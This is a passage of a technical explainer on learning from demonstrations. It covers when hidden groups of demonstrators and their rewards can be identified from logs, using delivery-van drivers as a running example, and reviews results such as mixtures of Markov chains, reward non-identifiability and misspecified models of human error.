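Suppose people choose between A and B, and 75% of all choices are A. In population X, half the people are experts who always choose A and the other half flip a coin. In population Y, 90% of the people choose A five times in six, and the other 10% always choose B. People in X differ only in skill, since nobody there prefers B, while Y contains a minority with the opposite goal.

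| Choices by the same person | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Two choices each** | | |
| AA | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| One of each | 25% | 25% |
| BB | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| **Three choices each** | | |
| AAA | 56.3% | 52.1% |
| Two A's and one B | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| One A and two B's | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| BBB | 6.3% | 10.4% |

One choice per person shows only the 75%. Two choices don't help, because each possible pair is equally common in both populations. A third choice separates them. The clearest difference is in the people who chose A exactly once, who are three times as common in X. If X and Y were the only candidates, three choices from each of 50 people would typically favor the right one by more than 100 to 1.

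But with two choices per person, X and Y are only the ends of a continuous range of populations that fit the data. For example, about 74% of people could choose A nine times in ten while the rest choose it one time in three. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) uses simulated data from two groups to show that, with two trials per person, the estimates spread over the entire range of populations that fit. Adding more people would not narrow that range.

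### Why two groups need three choices

Someone who chooses A with probability $p$ chooses it twice in a row with probability $p^2$ and three times with probability $p^3$. The population averages of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$ are the first three moments of $p$, written $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$. In both populations $m_1 = 0.75$ and $m_2 = 0.625$, but $m_3$ is 0.5625 in X and 0.5208 in Y. Every other entry in the table follows from these moments. For example, the share of people who choose one of each is $2(m_1 - m_2)$. A log with $n$ choices per person therefore determines only the first $n$ moments.

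A population with two groups has three unknowns: each group's probability of choosing A, and one group's share. Three moments are enough to solve for them. The two probabilities are the roots of some quadratic equation $p^2 = c_1 p - c_0$. Since this equation holds for every person, it also holds on average. Multiplying it by $p$ before averaging gives a second equation:

$$m_2 = c_1 m_1 - c_0, \qquad m_3 = c_1 m_2 - c_0 m_1$$

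For X, the solution is $c_1 = 1.5$ and $c_0 = 0.5$, and the roots are 1 for the experts and 0.5 for the coin-flippers. For Y, the same steps give roots of 5/6 and 0. Without $m_3$, there is only one equation for two unknowns, so a range of answers fits.

$K$ groups have $K$ probabilities and $K-1$ free shares, or $2K-1$ unknowns. The learner needs at least that many choices per person, so five groups need nine. According to *Mixtures of Experts Models*, Teicher showed in 1961 that $2K-1$ choices are also enough. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, extended the result to observations of any kind, such as steering angles, without assuming anything about how each group behaves. They also constructed pairs of populations like X and Y to prove that $2K-2$ observations are not always enough, whatever the value of $K$.

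Giving people more than two options can reduce the number of observations needed per person. Three are then enough to recover the groups if no group's action probabilities are a weighted sum of the other groups', a result that Vandermeulen and Scott credit to Allman and colleagues. Three groups can never meet this condition with only two options.

It also helps if each person faces several different choices instead of the same one repeatedly. *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) gives a condition for recovering groups of patients who take different tests. Applied to two-way choices, it requires $2\lceil\log_2 K\rceil + 1$ different choices for $K$ groups. Eight groups would therefore need seven choices, instead of the fifteen needed when the same choice is repeated. The guarantee is "generic", meaning that it fails only for coincidental combinations of probabilities.

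### What disappears with the link between choices

Recovering the groups depends on knowing which choices came from the same person. Suppose a company stores each choice as a separate row and deletes everything that links one row to another. The data from X and Y then look the same, with 75% of choices being A, no matter how many choices each person made. A population in which everyone chooses A 75% of the time would also fit. Collecting more rows only makes the estimate of that 75% more precise.

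The separate rows of driving logs still show what people did on average in each state. This average gives more weight to the groups that visit the state most often, and it is the policy that pooling would learn. Hausman and colleagues could still separate a robot's behaviors from shuffled steps, probably because the robot's state includes its speed, which nearly identifies the behavior.

A strong assumption about how choices vary with circumstances can partly replace knowing which choices came from the same person. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) gives two ways to identify the groups: link several choices by the same person, or observe a clear enough pattern within each group as the circumstances change. Suppose each driver's chance of stopping at an amber light rises with distance along a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that the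 Boltzmann model also produces. The average of two such curves can have a flat step in the middle that no single curve has, so the step is evidence of two groups. This inference works only if real drivers follow the assumed curve. If individual drivers' curves also have a flat step, the learner will wrongly split one group into two.

The link can also mislead, because the $2K-1$ result assumes that a person's choices are independent once we know their group. Imagine a third population in which everyone is alike. Each person's first choice is A 75% of the time. After that, they repeat their previous choice out of habit one time in three, and otherwise choose afresh with the same 75% chance of A. Their pairs are also 62.5% AA, 25% mixed and 12.5% BB. The difference again shows up in three choices, this time in their order. In X and Y, AAB and ABA are equally common, but in the habit population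 AAB is more common than ABA (10.4% against 6.3%).

### Trajectories as Markov chains

Each step in a trajectory depends on the one before, so theorists model the data as a mixture of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A driver with a fixed policy produces one such chain, and a fleet with several hidden groups of drivers produces a mixture.

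Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*, showed that under mild conditions, trails of three states determine all the chains. This works because in a single chain, once we know the middle state, the first state gives no further information about the last. For example, if drivers who reach a junction from the depot tend to leave it by a different road from drivers who come from the highway, either the log must contain more than one chain or the state must omit relevant information.

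*Markovletics* (2024) lists the conditions for three-state trails: the chains must differ in every state, and some trails must start in each state. These conditions are mild mathematically but harder to meet with data from a fleet. For example, two groups of drivers who behave identically on an empty highway violate the first condition.

The method can also need an enormous amount of data, because it estimates how common every possible triple of states is, and twenty states have 8,000 triples. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) reports that methods based on three-state trails needed 100 million of them to bring the classification error below 10%. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (2023) reports that both the method of Gupta and colleagues and expectation-maximization quickly got worse when at least one chain was disconnected,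 as a chain would be if it described drivers who never cross the river that divides their city.

Economists have a similar result for people of hidden types who make a series of decisions. In 2009, Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu showed that observing each person for three periods can be enough to recover the types if the environment responds to every type in the same way. The circumstances must also take at least as many different values as there are types, and changes in them must affect the types' choices differently.

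### Longer trajectories, fewer of them

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, developed a method that needs far fewer but longer trajectories. For each trajectory, it estimates how often each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These estimates are noisy, so the method uses all the trajectories together to find the few directions in which the groups differ, and ignores variation in other directions. It then measures the distance between every two trajectories and puts close ones in the same group. Each distance combines estimates from two stretches of each trajectory, far apart in time, so that a chance error in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

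The required trajectory length depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process takes to forget where it started. With $K$ groups and $S$ states, Kausik and colleagues prove that on the order of $K^2 S$ trajectories, each about $K^{3/2}$ mixing times long, are enough to assign every trajectory to the right group. These figures leave out logarithmic terms and factors for how much the groups differ. If the difference between two groups is half as large, the guarantee requires 256 times as many trajectories, each 64 times as long. Kausik and colleagues call these factors conservative, and their method worked in an experiment with 1,000 trajectories.

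In that experiment, an agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid in one of two environments. The second environment more often pushed it toward the worst neighboring square. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and the grouping improved sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long. The full method reached an average accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximization from random starts and about 50% for guessing.

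The guarantee doesn't directly cover demonstrators who differ in policy, because the groups must differ in how the environment responds to them. Van drivers share the same roads, so this difference is zero. In the experiment, the agent followed the same policy in both environments. One way around the problem is to count the action as part of the state. Drivers with different policies then produce different Markov chains, which the theorem covers, but the number of states rises to $S$ times the number of actions.

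Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, studied the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. This rate falls exponentially as the trajectories get longer or the difference between the chains increases. They measured the difference between two chains by averaging the differences in their next-state probabilities across all states, with more weight on states that the process visits often. Their method comes close to the lowest possible error rate and, unlike that of Kausik and colleagues, does not need problem-specific quantities that nobody would know in practice.

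If the two drivers who stop at 88% and 62% of amber lights are otherwise identical, and amber lights make up one decision in twenty, a trip of 100 decisions includes only five informative ones. Those five would typically shift the odds between the drivers by a factor of two or three, which is too little to sort trips reliably.

| Setting | Length | How the groups must differ | What the data must cover |
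|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-way choices | $2K-1$ choices per person | In their probability of choosing A | The same choice each time |
| Three-state trails (Gupta and colleagues) | 3 states | In every state | Trails that start in every state |
| Longer trajectories (Kausik and colleagues) | About $K^{3/2}$ mixing times | For any two groups, in at least one state and action | Both groups often reach that state and action |
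| Longer trajectories (Lee and colleagues) | Longer when the groups are more alike | On average, weighted by visits | Every group can reach every state |

The two results for longer trajectories apply better to continuing tasks, such as driving around a city all day, than to tasks that end, such as a robot fitting a nut over a rod. Once a task ends, the process stays in the final state, so in the long run it spends all its time in a state where the demonstrators no longer differ.

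### Knowing the groups without knowing who is in them

A learner can recover the groups perfectly and still not know which group each person belongs to. In population X, a person who chooses A three times has an 89% chance (0.5/0.5625) of being an expert and an 11% chance of being a coin-flipper. Data from more people won't change these probabilities, but more choices from the same person will. If the next seven are also A, the probability that the person is an expert rises to 99.9%.

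More people and longer trajectories can partly substitute for each other in estimating the groups' policies. In the guarantee of Kausik and colleagues, making trajectories eight times as long reduces the squared error of the estimated probabilities by a factor of four. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) improves this to a factor of eight for a simple mixture of two chains, so each extra step helps as much as it would in a new trajectory. This stronger guarantee requires more and longer trajectories.

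### The fit does not name the better group

Even when only one set of groups fits the data, the order of the groups is arbitrary. A learner that recovers X finds one group that always chooses A and another that chooses it half the time, but nothing marks either as the expert group. Five groups can be listed in 120 orders, all of which fit equally well. Lee and colleagues match the found groups to the true groups in whichever way gives the fewest errors, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the learner can identify which group to imitate.

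*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) works through the ambiguity for a language model that repeatedly judges whether items meet a criterion. Suppose 30% of the items are good, meaning they meet the criterion, and the model wrongly accepts 10% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones. The same judgments would result if 70% of the items were good and the model wrongly accepted 80% of the bad items and wrongly rejected 90% of the good ones. The paper excludes the second possibility by assuming the model does better than chance, which here means its two error rates add up to less than 1.

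Imitation methods also need an assumption of this kind. ILEED distinguishes the components by assuming that the random one is bad. LEOS-IL makes no such assumption, so it can return every skill level $\alpha_i$ as $1-\alpha_i$. In the main test by Pan and colleagues, the six true levels were 0.10, 0.26, 0.42, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.90. An inverted fit would give the same six numbers but assign them to the wrong demonstrators, so nobody could spot the mistake from the list alone.

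Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels of a few state-action pairs, and they flip all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong. They used five pairs in the main tests. On Ant, the final score was 5,434 with one pair and 6,085 with five when skills ranged widely, and 5,810 with one and 5,932 with five when all the demonstrators were bad. They consider these results similar.

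Checking one pair is enough when the labels are more than 99% accurate, apart from a possible inversion. When all the demonstrators were bad, accuracy on Ant was as low as 90%. At that accuracy, having the expert check one random pair would leave the method inverted about 10% of the time. A majority vote over five pairs would reduce this to about 1%. The check takes little effort, but it works only if the expert can recognize a good action shown in isolation.

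### How many groups, and how small

The uniqueness results only rule out other populations with the same number of groups or fewer. Suppose half the people choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. With three choices per person, a population with three groups can produce exactly the same distribution of records: about 28% of people choose A 90% of the time, about 28% choose it 10% of the time, and about 44% choose it half the time. Three choices per person therefore identify the two groups only if we already know that there are no more than two.

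Kausik and colleagues suggest estimating the number of groups by counting the large eigenvalues of a matrix built from next-state probabilities. In any given state, $K$ groups have at most $K$ different sets of these probabilities, so the matrix has at most $K$ large eigenvalues, and the rest should be close to zero. In the grid experiment, this gave the correct count of two. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* uses singular values, a closely related quantity, in the same way. This approach can undercount, because a group whose behavior is a blend of two others adds no new large eigenvalue. Kausik and colleagues also cite a result by Fitzpatrick and Stewart that likelihood-based methods can give the wrong number even with infinite data.

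Small groups are especially easy to miss. The number of trajectories that Kausik and colleagues' guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share, so a 1% group needs 100 times as many as a 10% group. When the number of groups is limited, splitting a large group may also improve the fit more than separating a small one. Suppose that ten of 1,000 trips come from drivers who avoid the school. If splitting the other 990 into two slightly different driving styles raises the log-likelihood by 0.1 per trip, the total gain is 99. Giving the ten trips their own group would have to raise it by 9.9 per trip to match that.

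### When the data are good enough but the search fails

Identifiability guarantees that a unique right answer exists, but not that an algorithm will find it. According to *Markovletics*, nobody has proved that expectation-maximization converges to the right answer for mixtures of Markov chains, although it often works well in practice. A better starting point helps, as it did for LiMIIRL. Kausik and colleagues start from their own grouping without treating it as certain. With two groups, they give each trajectory a 90% initial probability of belonging to its assigned group, which they find makes the best solution easier to reach.

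LEOS-IL needs more restarts when the demonstrators' skills are closer together. Pan and colleagues needed one start on each robot when the skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When the skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, they needed an average of 2.8 to 9.8 starts, depending on the robot. They accept a result only if the variance of the estimated skills is at least 0.0005. Six people with skills spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.12 have a variance of about 0.0002, so the method would reject a correct estimate and keep restarting until it found a wrong one with a larger variance.

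## When a goal can be told apart from a lack of skill

Suppose a learner has recovered every group's policy exactly, and the drivers in one group always brake long before a junction. They may be cautious and want a wide margin, they may judge distance badly, or they may wrongly believe that the van has weak brakes. More trips on the same roads won't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the behavior the learner already knows. A company building a self-driving van would probably want to copy the caution but not the mistakes.

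### Many rewards behind one policy

Even if we knew that a driver was skilled and well informed, we couldn't fully determine the reward from the policy. Suppose a driver near a junction can either brake and arrive slowly or coast and arrive fast. The driver has a precision of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and brakes 88% of the time. Braking must then have an action value 2 units higher than coasting. The driver might like braking early and get a reward of 2 for the act itself, or might not care about braking but get a reward of 2.22 one step later for arriving slowly, which is worth 0.9 × 2.22 ≈ 2 at the moment of choice.

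Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. Their demonstrator follows a version of the Boltzmann model in which $\lambda$ is the inverse of precision, so a higher $\lambda$ means more random choices. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

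$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

With 100 states and three actions, a reward function consists of 300 numbers. The policy gives us only 200, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, or a third of the total. We would learn even less from a driver who never made a random choice, since we would see which action is best but not by how much.

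These rewards can predict different behavior in a new situation. If ice stopped the brakes from slowing the van, the driver who likes braking would still brake 88% of the time. The driver who wants to arrive slowly would have no reason to prefer either action and would brake 50% of the time.

### Precision and the size of the reward

Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the precision $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is unknown, the learner has the same problem as with the two drivers at amber lights, because behavior depends only on the product of precision and the difference in value.

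The product also stays the same if both numbers change sign. A driver with a precision of −2 who values coasting 1 unit more than braking would brake 88% of the time, because a negative precision makes the worse option more likely. In the limit of infinite positive and negative precision, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every choice wrong. IRLEED and most other methods exclude this possibility by requiring precision to be zero or higher, which is a sensible assumption about people but doesn't come from the data.

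Economists have argued about the same problem under the name of scale and taste. Suppose we fit a choice model to two commuters. One has weights of −0.2 per minute of travel and −0.4 per dollar of fare, and the other has −0.1 and −0.2. Their tastes are the same in that both would pay 50 cents to save a minute. The first commuter's larger weights may mean that they care more about both time and money, or that their choices are less random. We can still infer the 50 cents a minute, because scale multiplies both weights and cancels out of their ratio.

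Separating scale from tastes is harder when tastes also vary from person to person. Some economists tried to measure the two separately with models that gave each person a random scale alongside random tastes. In 2012, Stephane Hess and John Rose argued that this doesn't work because a change in a person's scale is the same as a proportional change in all of that person's tastes, so the models describe one kind of variation in two ways. In their view, the models fit better because they allow a more flexible range of tastes, and the better fit isn't evidence that they measure scale.

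### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from a single precision number to every possible way of turning goals into behavior. They start from the premise that a person's policy is the output of a planner applied to a reward:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner $p$ contains all the person's skill, habits and false beliefs. For simplicity, the learner is assumed to know the policy and the environment perfectly.

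Every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores the reward it is given and always returns $\pi$. A learner that assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward.

New environments can resolve some of the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe, but they may not help when the planner is unrestricted, because it can behave in any way in each new environment. An agent that acts without knowing the reward can also incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy an agent picks, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

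Results like this usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, which is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that it doesn't help in this case. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They then construct three absurd explanations that are very short. Applied to the early brakers, these are:

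| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Brakes early whatever the reward is |
| 1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Adding a few lines to a program for the true explanation turns it into a program for any of these absurd ones. The longer program runs the true planner on the true reward to get the policy, then builds an absurd explanation from that policy. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation, so a preference for short programs can't eliminate it.

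The same reasoning applies to reversed goals. If we negate the reward in the true explanation and have the planner negate it again before planning, the new explanation predicts the same behavior and is about equally simple. Under this explanation, a driver who skillfully avoids collisions actually wants them but plans so badly that none ever happen. A van that adopted the reversed goal and planned well would try to crash.

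Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of their social security number affect what they will pay for things, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation were among the simplest, its reverse would be too.

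Program length depends on the choice of programming language, which leaves a loophole. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since anyone who designed a language to favor the true explanation would already have to know that explanation.

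They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People seem to share such assumptions, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The result therefore means that part of each inference about goals rests on something other than observed behavior, not that every such inference is hopeless. For that part, methods in this field usually rely on the Boltzmann model with a positive precision.

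### Assumptions about human error

One reply is to specify the likely mistakes in advance, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the method as using Bayesian inference to estimate particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences.

Some biases can be detected in behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A person with a fixed discount factor and stable goals would not switch, so if we assume the goals are stable, the switch is evidence about how the person plans.

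But a learner can also attribute the wrong bias to a demonstrator. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline anyway. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant with this belief could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

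Shah and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans's warning that a wrong model of human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations to measure the effect of using a wrong model. They compared a learner that knew each simulated person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann model with a precision of 10. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the reward easier to infer. In one case, a short-sighted person took a nearby reward because a better one was too far away for them to notice, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal.

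Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by training a neural network to imitate the planner. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The reversed planner also meets this assumption, so they added one of two further assumptions.

In the easier version, the learner is given the person's reward for some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its reward estimates for the remaining tasks until the predicted behavior matches the person's. In the harder version, the learner is given none of the rewards, but it assumes the person is close to optimal and biases the network toward good planning while it estimates the rewards.

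Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results much more than learning the bias helped, even when some of the rewards were known. This is a weakness of the networks used, and with a better one the gain might exceed the loss. Learning the planner would still require the extra assumptions.

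A person's errors can also change over time. For example, Mandlekar and colleagues' robot operators got faster with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it. The paper considers learners whose average shortfall from good performance shrinks toward zero, and learners who gradually approach a Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

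### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so the effects of a slightly wrong model matter a lot. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about these effects in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward weights is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this person is most likely to take in that state, so the error doesn't depend on unlucky data.

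To construct such a person, Hong and colleagues change the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data and leave everything else alone. A driver would have to be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 10.00 degrees but not by 10.01. They consider this unrealistic, and their main message is the encouraging result. It assumes that the person's choices respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further can't make them choose vanilla more. Under this assumption,

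$$\text{expected squared error in reward weights} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error of the model}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly behavior responds to the reward, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error when the learner has the wrong discount factor, but this bound can be too loose to be very reassuring. If there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8, their formula allows a divergence of up to 20. A model with a divergence that large could assign a probability of one in 500 million to an action that the person always takes.

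Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily, without sudden jumps, as the error in the model of human behavior grew. They simulated people who underestimated chance events, planned too little or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A model that blended near-optimal play with the players' average behavior recovered the reward more accurately as the human share increased.

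In all of these tests, though, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for a wrong model to produce a strange goal. Hong and colleagues also improved the model by moving it toward a human policy they already had. Somebody with an ordinary log can't do this, because the bound depends on how well the model predicts behavior under the person's true reward. A model that fits the log perfectly with the wrong reward could do very badly by that measure, and nobody could tell from the log.

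Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward, so their result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's. If we already have a nearly correct account of how people turn goals into actions, we can often infer the goals fairly well. But we can't establish from observed behavior alone that the account is nearly correct.

### Why more people can mean more unknowns

In IRLEED, demonstrator $i$ has a precision $\beta_i$ and pursues the shared reward weights $\theta$ plus a personal bias $\epsilon_i$. Beliaev and Pedarsani combine these in one of their proofs into a single list of weights:

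$$u_i = \beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

Each demonstrator's behavior depends only on $u_i$. With ten people and five reward features, unlimited data would determine at most 50 numbers, five per person. The model has 65 unknowns (five shared weights, 50 biases and ten precisions). We can choose any shared reward and any positive precisions, set each bias to $\epsilon_i = u_i/\beta_i - \theta$, and the model will reproduce everyone's behavior exactly. Adding people doesn't help, because each new person adds five known numbers and six unknown ones.

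Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward maximizes the likelihood of the data. But in the basic version of the model, every other shared reward does too, including the reverse of the true one.

We could determine the ten precisions by requiring everyone's total reward to have the same size, much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do. But this assumes that everyone cares equally strongly, which is the scale problem again. The five shared weights would still be undetermined.

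The penalty on large biases does pick out a shared reward. For fixed precisions and an exact fit, this is the average, mentioned earlier, of the $N$ personal rewards $w_i = u_i/\beta_i$:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

This average changes with the precisions, even when the drivers' behavior stays the same. Suppose the data give one driver a weight $u_1$ of 2 on highways and another driver a weight $u_2$ of −1. If both have a precision of 1, the shared weight is 0.5, so highways are good. If the first driver's precision is 4 instead, that driver's personal weight is only 0.5 and the shared weight is −0.25, so highways are bad.

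The penalty doesn't reliably find the precisions either. If we double every precision and halve every reward, behavior stays the same but the penalty falls to a quarter. Taken alone, the penalty therefore favors ever higher precisions and ever smaller rewards. These calculations describe a simplified, linear version of the method. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize the outputs of neural networks, and they start everyone at the same precision and adjust it slowly, which may limit the problem.

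The fit does not show whether a bias is a mistake or a preference, so calling the early brakers' bias an error is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### When several demonstrators do help

Comparing people who share a goal but face different circumstances can remove much of the ambiguity. The driver in the earlier example, who brakes 88% of the time, may want either to brake or to arrive slowly. If $x$ is the reward for braking and $y$ is the reward for arriving slowly, this driver's behavior implies that $x + 0.9y = 2$. Suppose a second driver has the same rewards and the same precision of 1, but a discount factor of 0.5, and brakes 80% of the time. The second driver's action values differ by 1.39, so $x + 0.5y = 1.39$. Solving the two equations gives a reward of about 0.6 for braking and 1.5 for arriving slowly.

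Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, or act in environments that respond differently to their actions, their policies usually determine the reward up to an added constant, which never changes behavior. The learner has to know both discount factors, both environments and the precision. The discount factors or environments must also differ enough that only one reward fits both policies, up to that constant.

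Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this last requirement into a test that a computer can run in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test combines the two experts' discount factors and transition probabilities into one large matrix. The reward is recoverable exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. When the experts act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to checking whether different actions lead to sufficiently different states. They also show that the reward is easier to recover if it is a weighted sum of a few known features.

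They found one kind of problem that no number of experts can solve. If the state includes the weather, which drivers can't influence, their choices can't reveal how much they like sunshine for its own sake. This gap is usually harmless, because a reward for sunshine alone can't affect anyone's decisions unless they gain some influence over the weather.

Small differences between experts are a bigger practical problem. If the second driver had a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.5 and cared only about arriving slowly, they would brake 87.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the first driver. Detecting this difference reliably would take tens of thousands of choices from each driver. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that errors in the estimated policies can badly distort the solution when the equations are nearly redundant.

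These results assume that the experts share a goal, but with an unlabeled log we don't know whether they do. We can partly check this assumption when there are more than two actions. There are then more equations than unknowns, so often no single reward will fit two experts with different goals. If we can't find one that fits, the cause could be different goals, wrong discount factors or mistakes that the Boltzmann model doesn't allow.

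### When nobody knows how far ahead people look

Driving logs don't record discount factors, so the learner can get them wrong. In the example with two drivers, suppose the learner gives the second driver a discount factor of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.5. The equations still have an exact solution, but the reward for braking is now about −0.8. The learner concludes that the drivers dislike braking and do it only because they place a high value on arriving slowly.

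Yao and colleagues show that this can happen in general. With the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains the experts' policies, or a unique reward does but may be false. In one of their small test environments with two experts, they found a reward that fit perfectly for every pair of discount factors they tried, so a perfect fit could not reveal a wrong guess. About 40% of these rewards worked badly when an agent used them in new tasks.

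Yao and colleagues added a third expert and searched discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three test environments, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit. A third expert helps because each expert adds an equation for every combination of state and action, but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. Three experts won't always be enough. In the example with a single braking decision, no number of drivers would be enough, because each new driver adds one equation and one unknown discount factor.

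This search used exact policies. The algorithm Yao and colleagues propose for actual use accepts an approximate match, and they note that this lets in more false solutions. They leave for future work the case where both goals and planning horizons vary.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

A company that wanted to know why its drivers brake early could learn more from two tests than from another year of logs. It could ask them to stop as late as they safely can on a test track. It could also teach them the van's true stopping distance and see whether they drive differently on the road.

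| Explanation | On the test track | On the road, after learning the stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| The driver wants a wide margin | Brakes late | Still brakes early |
| The driver thinks the brakes are weak | Brakes early | Brakes later |
| The driver judges distance badly | Brakes early | Still brakes early |

The test track works because drivers there are given a goal. It is a practical version of Shah and colleagues' easier case, in which the learner studies how someone plans when the reward is known and applies the result elsewhere. It also helps rule out the reversed driver. If we accept that drivers adopt the goal they are given, someone who is told to stop safely and does so is evidently not a very bad planner who wants to crash. Robot datasets in which operators perform assigned tasks have some of the same advantage.

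A learner can also choose the environments in which it watches an expert. Rolland and colleagues describe work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh in which a learner that does this can recover the reward almost completely. For the driver who might like braking or might like arriving slowly, the most useful choice would be a road where braking early doesn't make the driver arrive more slowly. A random selection of ordinary roads might not include one. Asking the driver takes less effort, but it relies on people knowing why they do what they do.

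Any of these tests can mislead if people plan differently in the test than in daily work. Shah and colleagues think it reasonable to expect people to plan the same way in variations of one task, but not across different kinds of task, where they may use different rules of thumb. A driver may judge distances more carefully when an examiner is watching than when there are forty parcels left to deliver. The tests also compare one person's behavior in different situations, so a company that has removed the driver numbers from its logs can't match the results to the trips it wants to explain.

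## What goes wrong when different goals are averaged into one reward

A company that trains a self-driving van usually wants one policy, even if its drivers have different goals. The usual way to get one is to average, but people use that word for at least four operations, and each fails differently.

### Four operations called averaging

Suppose a crate lies in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. A learner that outputs a single steering angle and minimizes its squared error will average these actions, steer at zero degrees, and hit the crate. A policy that gives a probability to each angle avoids the crash because it can put half its probability on each side and none in the middle.

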